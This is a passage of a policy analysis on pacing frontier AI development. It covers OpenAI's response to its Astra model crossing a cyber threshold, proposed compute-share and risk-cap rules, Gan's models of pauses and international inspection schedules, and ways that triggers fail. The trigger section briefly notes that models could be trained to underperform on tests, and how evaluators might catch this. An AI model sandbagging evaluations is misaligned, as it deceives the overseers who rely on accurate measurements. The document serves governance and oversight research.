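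On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of tests, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the preliminary evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training.

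OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that a model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI decided to limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

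This case is useful mainly because OpenAI acted on the possibility of danger. Waiting for confirmation would have delayed the stronger controls by 25 days, while staff were already working with the model. A regulator could likewise require temporary controls as soon as evaluators cannot rule out a dangerous ability, and lasting ones after they confirm it.

However, OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests, decided when the model had crossed the threshold and chose the consequences. Phrases such as "many well-protected systems" leave a lot to its judgement. The threshold also applies only to OpenAI. In Gan's model of three competing laboratories, when one adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, the others slow only part of the way to that pace. The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests public thresholds for automated AI research. If a company exceeded one, the government would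 encourage it to shift resources to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications.

### Proposals for pacing US developers

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports. The following month the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four options, which it calls tentative:

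| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They could prepare training data beforehand for later use |
| Minimum shares | 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | They could train on data from their customers |
| Older models for research | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Auditors must recognise when a model is helping |
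| Cap on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors must estimate the risk accurately under pressure from companies |

Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control over humanity's future. The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest measure, move to either minimum shares or older models, and then work towards the cap. It considers the cap the best option if assessors are competent, because the cap would let a company go faster whenever it showed that doing so was safe.

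Publication is meant to solve the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research, which also affects subsidies. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would have to give the results to its competitors. The AI Futures Project suggests starting the share at about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if companies used it all for capabilities, and raising it once the rules worked.

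The group would begin strict pacing at roughly the point where AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median estimates for that date range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict pacing would already be worthwhile, but all support a moderate trial now. By the time everyone agrees that AI has reached the milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. But starting early may use up part of the US lead, and it delays the milestone more than it lengthens the dangerous period afterwards.

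#### Limiting both danger and delay

A government that caps risk may also promise that development will not fall too far behind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether it can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is. The paper uses the 18-month scenario from Gan's model of competing laboratories but allows for a foreign rival that would need about a year to catch up, so development may take at most 30 months.

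Without any safety knowledge, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research must halve the danger about 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if the laboratory does nothing else, so the research takes at least 17.2 months in total. If productivity is only a fraction a of the assumed level, the minimum rises to 17.2/a months. When a is below 0.57, this exceeds 30 months and no rule can satisfy both promises.

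Gan also finds a schedule that works when a is at least 0.69. The laboratory spends 12 months on safety research alone and then follows its original development path. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. At a = 0.69, this schedule leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, but customers receive no service until the 30 months are over. It is not known whether any schedule works when a is between 0.57 and 0.69.

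A late trigger makes both promises harder to keep. At full speed, the danger first exceeds the cap after 13.1 months. Under Gan's formulas, if all spare computing power goes to safety, a pause at the start needs to last about 4.5 months to keep the rest of development under the cap, while one that begins only when the danger reaches the cap needs about 10.7 months. Even with the full 12 months, the late pause works only if safety research is at least 93% as productive as assumed, compared with 69% for the early pause.

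Pausing later can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and older safety knowledge loses its value. In a version where productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, a 12-month pause works best if it starts after 9.2 months. Pausing then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, only about three points more than pausing immediately.

The rule also determines what happens if safety research is less productive than assumed. At half the assumed productivity, a cap that slows development whenever necessary would delay it by 25 months instead of 12. Minimum shares would keep the delay fixed but let the danger vary, and if safety research achieved nothing, they would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points because the laboratory would spend longer operating dangerous systems. Gan's figures rest on judgements about a hypothetical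 scenario, so they are more useful for comparing rules than for setting a date.

#### Rivals and review dates

The ranking of these rules can change when a foreign rival keeps racing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) compares the probability of catastrophe from the leading country alone with the total from both countries. The cap lowers the leader's probability from 75% to 65% but raises the total from 80% to 97%. Requiring older models for research raises the total to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when systems are most dangerous, and give the rival time to reach the same level.

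A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, lowers the total to 29% if the danger from both countries ends when either one finishes. If the rival remains dangerous until it finishes too, the total is 94%, so a government should not treat its own pause as a substitute for an agreement.

An agreement needs review dates because computing power keeps growing while both countries pause. In Gan's scenario it doubles every six months, an assumption separate from the growth in task length. If the weaker country secretly broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a breach would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

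Inspections must be frequent enough to deter cheating but cheap enough for both countries to accept. In the worked example, deterrence requires a detection rate of 0.383/w per month, where w is the number of months available to respond. The countries will pay for a rate of at most 0.056 per month, so the agreement can last only until month 18.9, when w falls to 6.9 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
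|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |

These dates depend on invented national payoffs. When Gan uses the scenario's own catastrophe risks instead, cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Negotiators should therefore base review dates on how much time each side would have to respond, and update that estimate as computing power grows.

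### How triggers fail

A trigger tied to a test score may never fire if the best models all score near the maximum or the margins of error become very wide. A regulator can prevent this by treating the loss of a reliable measurement as a trigger in itself. Companies could also train models to underperform on tests. The AI Futures Project expects that evaluators could often detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks and reviewing how the company developed it.

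When companies set their own triggers, the warning signs are vague definitions, tests that outsiders cannot repeat, thresholds that always lie just beyond the latest model, and disagreement with outside evaluators. For example, METR thought that Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold that the company believed it had not reached. Letting outside assessors decide only partly solves this, because companies will press them for favourable estimates. Minimum shares of computing power are harder to evade, because a breach is easier to prove than a biased judgement.

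Companies and governments may also move a threshold once a model reaches it. A revision is suspect if it comes shortly before or after the trigger would have fired, especially if the stated reason is competition. Such a revision can even remove a commitment, as when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Some revisions are justified, because new evidence can show that a threshold was too strict. A regulator should therefore require evidence for each change, publish how the current model would fare under the old threshold, and apply the new threshold only to later models.

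Temporary rules can outlast their purpose. Two signs of this are renewals without new evidence and a stated purpose that changes at each review. Auditors who earn money from a rule, and large companies that have already paid to comply, may want to keep it. But ending a pause abruptly can be dangerous because computing power builds up during it. A regulator should therefore set both an expiry date and a gradual way out, such as raising the share of computing power allowed for capability research in steps and checking the results before each increase.
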